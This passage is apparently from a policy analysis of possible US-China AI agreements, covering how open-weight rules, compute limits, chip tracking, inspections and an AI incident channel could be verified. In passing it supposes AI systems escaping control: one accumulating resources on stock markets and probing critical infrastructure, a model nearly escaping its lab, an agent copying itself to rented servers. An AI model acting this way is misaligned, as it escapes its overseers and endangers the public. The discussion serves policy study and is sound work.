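| Joint tests | Two sets of results for the same model | CAISI and a Chinese institute, perhaps with a third country | Abilities and weak points of unreleased models |
| Incident alerts | An alert that arrives, but not one that the other side withholds | The receiving government, victims and security companies | Security failures, and what a secret model can do |
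| Limits on large training runs | Data centres, power use, chips and the chips' activity | Intelligence agencies and inspectors | Sites, code and models |
| Human control of weapons | Written rules and exercises, and perhaps records after an accident | The other side's armed forces, to a small extent | Command procedures and weapons software |

Rules on open weights would be the easiest to check because either government could download a published model and run the agreed tests. They would almost certainly detect a violation, but by then anyone else could have downloaded the model too, and it would be too late to prevent the harm. The rule would therefore work only if the threat of a penalty deterred developers from releasing the model.

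Open-weight models may become a less pressing issue. According to *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* (Fedasiuk, 2026), China's most powerful models are unlikely to remain freely downloadable. If they are closed, fewer dangerous weights will circulate, but American testers will lose their easiest way to examine Chinese models. MacCarthy and Schonander would leave open-source policy out of the talks.

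Joint tests are harder for closed models because a company could submit a less dangerous version than the one its own staff use. The testers would need proof that the two versions were the same.

Human control of weapons would be the hardest to check because a drone that waits for an officer's approval can look exactly like one that doesn't. A software update could also remove the approval step after inspectors leave. A pledge on autonomous weapons would therefore depend mostly on each army's wish to avoid accidents. China showed some sign of that wish in a 2021 position paper, which recognised that military AI could deepen strategic miscalculation and escalate conflicts (cited in Lonergan, 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*).

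### Could anyone find a secret training run?

An agreement that limits training has to specify how much computation is allowed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025), a draft treaty, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Three other proposals set limits between 10²⁵ and 10²⁷, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). The draft treaty would also ban keeping more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, together outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

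Rough arithmetic shows why Scher's team chose so few chips. If each H100 does about 400 trillion useful operations a second during training, 16 of them would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. A cluster of 1,000 would need a month, and one of 10,000 about three days.

Satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. Such a site needs large water-cooling equipment, which looks odd on a fairly small building. The cooling for 1,000 chips looks like the equipment on a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. In one test, an automatic classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four below that size.

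Satellites could help to enforce a limit of 10²⁷ operations, since a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips would take almost eight years to reach it. Satellites alone couldn't enforce the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴, because a cluster too small to spot could reach it within weeks.

All this assumes that nobody is trying to hide a site. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out a concealed site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they think the larger number would be difficult to hide. Their figure of 10,000 comes from a single piece of open research, and intelligence agencies may do better.

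Inspectors could also trace the chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners, but its list of large data centres accounts for only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for, which would be enough for many secret training runs.

New chips are easier to track because only a few companies make the most important components and machines. Only three companies make high-bandwidth memory, for example. But Huawei's supply chain is increasingly Chinese, so foreign inspectors would need Beijing's help to count the chips it makes.

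### Which methods are ready

In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) rate methods that the United States could introduce within about a year to enforce its export controls. They think the same methods could later help monitor an international agreement. The table combines their ratings with those of Baker and colleagues, who also cover more ambitious methods.

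| Method | Ready? | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inspections of data centres | Yes | Expensive, and a cheat can stage them |
| Whistleblowers and staff interviews | Yes | They depend on people's courage and honesty |
| National intelligence | Yes | A government may be unable to show its evidence |
| Timing signals to locate chips | Nearly, with early versions working | A chip can answer only once it is connected |
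| Recalling randomly chosen chips | Not yet tried for this purpose | It needs a register of chips and their owners |
| Power sensors and network taps on AI clusters | No | Unsolved technical and security problems |
| Chips that record their own work for inspectors | No | Each side must trust the chip's maker |

The timing method checks a chip's location using a secret key inside the chip. A server at a known location sends a message, the chip signs a reply, and the server measures the delay. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond through optical fibre, so if the round trip takes two milliseconds or less, the chip must be within about 200 kilometres of the server. The servers would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. Nvidia is developing a version of this method for its Blackwell chips. Someone could hide a chip's position by delaying its replies, and Chinese officials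 would have little reason to trust servers run by Nvidia.

Inspections are effective, but inspectors can be fooled. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. They allege that the scheme used dummy servers with copied serial-number stickers to deceive inspectors, and that one of the men posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check people's credentials and confirm that the machines work.

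The proposal to recall chips would be cheaper. The US government would pick a serial number at random, and the owner would have a day or two to deliver that chip to a nearby American embassy, which is too little time to fetch it from another country. Beijing is very unlikely to accept this for its own data centres, though it might consider a neutral collection point if American companies faced the same demand.

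Inspectors can know where a chip is without knowing what it is computing. In one method that Baker and colleagues describe, the operator declares a training run and keeps records of it. Inspectors then repeat small, randomly chosen parts of the run on a computer that both sides trust, and compare the results. They also use power meters in the data centre to check whether the declared work accounts for all the electricity used. An operator who cheated would have to produce convincing records and explain any electricity the declared work doesn't account for. The method could keep most of the model secret, but researchers still have to build the trusted computers and test whether a clever operator could fool them.

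That leaves people as the most readily available source of information. Large violations require many staff, some with rare skills. One expert told Baker and colleagues that the United States has only 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, so inspectors could offer a safe way to report chip sabotage to most of the people who might help with it. But a Chinese engineer who told Americans about a secret project could face prison, and so might an American who told China about one. The two governments would have to legalize narrow reports to a named body, and informants would have to believe that the protection was real.

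The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors interview staff at a facility. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) cites this precedent and warns that AI research is hard to detect because it needs relatively few chips. A joint ban on research into self-improving AI, like the ban Casar wants in the United States, would therefore depend more on informants and interviews than on satellites.

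Inspectors would do best to combine several methods. In the 1980s the International Atomic Energy Agency relied heavily on routine inspections of facilities, which is partly why it missed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. It later began to consider a much wider range of information about each country.

### The incident channel as a test case

The incident channel is a good first test because the two governments have already agreed to it. It includes no verification or enforcement, so Lonergan would judge it as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that helps rivals avoid misreading each other. Even to meet this modest standard, the governments still have to settle who answers, what counts as an incident and what happens next.

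In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department run the American end with technical help from CAISI. China's foreign ministry could run the other end with the Cyberspace Administration, or the Cyberspace Administration could take the lead. They prefer civilian hosts because political disputes disrupt military channels more easily than civilian ones. The existing defence telephone link also requires 48 hours' notice for a call, which is too long when responding to an AI system attacking power stations.

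Trade officials negotiated the agreement, and they may want to keep control of it. Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both governments, where the people who understand the models are not the ones with power. Bessent has Trump's backing but a small staff. CAISI has the most testing expertise in the US government but little political protection. In April 2026 the White House pushed out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job because he had worked at Anthropic. Each end of the channel would need an engineer who can read a technical report and an official who can act on it within the hour.

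Elmgren and Koh define an incident as an event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour "endangers human life or property" and requires an urgent large-scale response. This would include a criminal gang's theft of a frontier model's weights if the gang was about to use them for attacks. It would probably exclude OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face, since that attack didn't require a large-scale response. If so, the channel might not have been used during the most serious incidents of summer 2026.

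In October, Senator Maria Cantwell proposed a hotline with a different threshold. It would cover a major malfunction, loss of control or other serious incident that threatened either country's security, according to IANS's *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China* (2026).

The wording matters in a hypothetical case from Lawfare, in which China is the first to discover that an AI system from a laboratory in a third country has started to accumulate resources on the world's stock markets and is trying to get into critical infrastructure. China ought to alert Washington, but Bessent's description of the channel in November covered only incidents involving a country's own models.

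Elmgren and Koh would also handle clearly hostile acts by a state through other channels, which makes sense because a spy agency won't report its own operation. But an alert would be most useful in the first hours of an attack, when nobody may know whether a government, a gang or a faulty agent is responsible. It would be safer to allow an alert about any serious incident and argue about blame later.

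An alert is useful only if it is followed up. The receiving side should at least confirm receipt, name a technical contact and say whether it sees the same problem. The sender should provide enough detail for the other country to protect its networks, without handing over the model. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, would add a joint review after each incident. Their template is a long-running maritime safety forum between the two countries' armed forces, which suggests such talks can last if the meetings are regular and the agenda is narrow.

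Either side might still stay silent because its officials may not know about the incident. A government can pass on only what companies or its own agencies have discovered. Workshop slides in NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguish continuous sharing of safety knowledge from a formal report to a government body. The channel depends on developers first making formal reports, but no federal law clearly requires every American frontier developer to do so. The Future Society (2026) also lists late detection and the difficulty of rewarding disclosure among the main weaknesses in preparing for AI incidents.

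Officials who do know of an incident may prefer to keep quiet, partly because an alert might reveal what a secret model can do. Suppose a government loses 10 in embarrassment and exposed secrets if it sends an alert, and 40 if the other side later discovers that it hid the incident. It does better by staying silent as long as the chance of discovery is below 25%. These numbers are again illustrative, but they suggest that governments are more likely to report incidents that are hard to hide. An attack on foreign companies will probably come to light anyway, so the government responsible might as well report it. If a laboratory catches a model just before it escapes, outsiders may never find out, so the government has less reason to report it.

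The two governments could make honest reporting less risky by agreeing not to use an alert as grounds for sanctions. They could also use the channel for minor matters, as Elmgren and Koh recommend, so that sending a message doesn't look like admitting a disaster. Regular drills would give outsiders some evidence that the channel works, but not that either government would use it in a crisis, since Chinese officials have often left earlier hotlines unanswered.

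### Comparing tests, and duties before release

In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment proposes that the two countries start by comparing how they test models for extreme risks and how they organise "red teams", groups that try to make a model misbehave. He sees more common ground than in 2024, partly because Shanghai AI Laboratory has developed its own tests. According to Singer, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the lab's results were similar to Anthropic's.

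Singer rejects any deal that trades American chips for Chinese safety promises. He also says neither side should explain how it prompts models to reveal sensitive data, or share specialist knowledge in fields such as biology that could increase the danger. But a good red team's methods are largely ways to break a model, so if the experts remove everything an attacker could use, they may be left with general advice that both sides already know. They could probably still compare how many attempts a test needs, or ways to tell when a model recognises that it is being tested.

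The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, puts more weight on loss of control and on regular contact. Steven Kelly of the institute and two other specialists went to China shortly before the May summit. In *Ahead of Beijing* (2026), they report finding a basis for structured talks on loss of control. In September, Kelly and colleagues argued that the two governments need "a habit of talking" before the first AI crisis.

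Regular contact would help officials to recognise an unusual message and know whom to call back. Still, specialists who agree at an unofficial meeting can't commit their governments. To keep talks about loss of control from remaining abstract, officials could work through a specific case, such as an agent that has copied itself to rented servers in both countries.

Asia Society expects a looser arrangement to emerge over at least one or two years. Technical bodies would compare evaluations, while security officials and diplomats would provide political oversight. The two countries would start with narrow measures on risks they both recognise, such as cyberattacks and biological misuse, and might later add loss of control and self-improving AI.

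Cyberattacks are an awkward place to start, because each country suspects the other of hacking it and would learn something useful from the other's tests. Asia Society itself suggests that biological, chemical and nuclear risks may be easier, since neither government wants such weapons to spread. The US National Nuclear Security Administration has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret environment since April 2024. The timetable is a bigger problem, because developers may release several generations of models in two years, and models could be out of date before officials finish designing the arrangement for them.

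The pre-release duties Abiri proposes could be fairly easy to check. Baker and colleagues point out that when a rule requires a company to do certain work, inspectors only have to confirm that the company did it as claimed. They don't have to search for hidden data centres, as they would to enforce a ban. If the company publishes the model's weights, the other country can also repeat the tests.

Even a duty to publish test results would change current practice. A September 2026 column in Jewish World Review noted that only five of 10 leading Chinese developers had reported safety results with any release over the previous year.

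Abiri acknowledges that American policy is an obstacle. The incidents of summer 2026 also showed that the release date may be too late for such duties to begin, so some checks would have to come before a company gives a new model access to tools or the internet. The two governments would also have to agree on the tests, because China's current chatbot assessments provide little evidence of whether a model would help someone attack a hospital.
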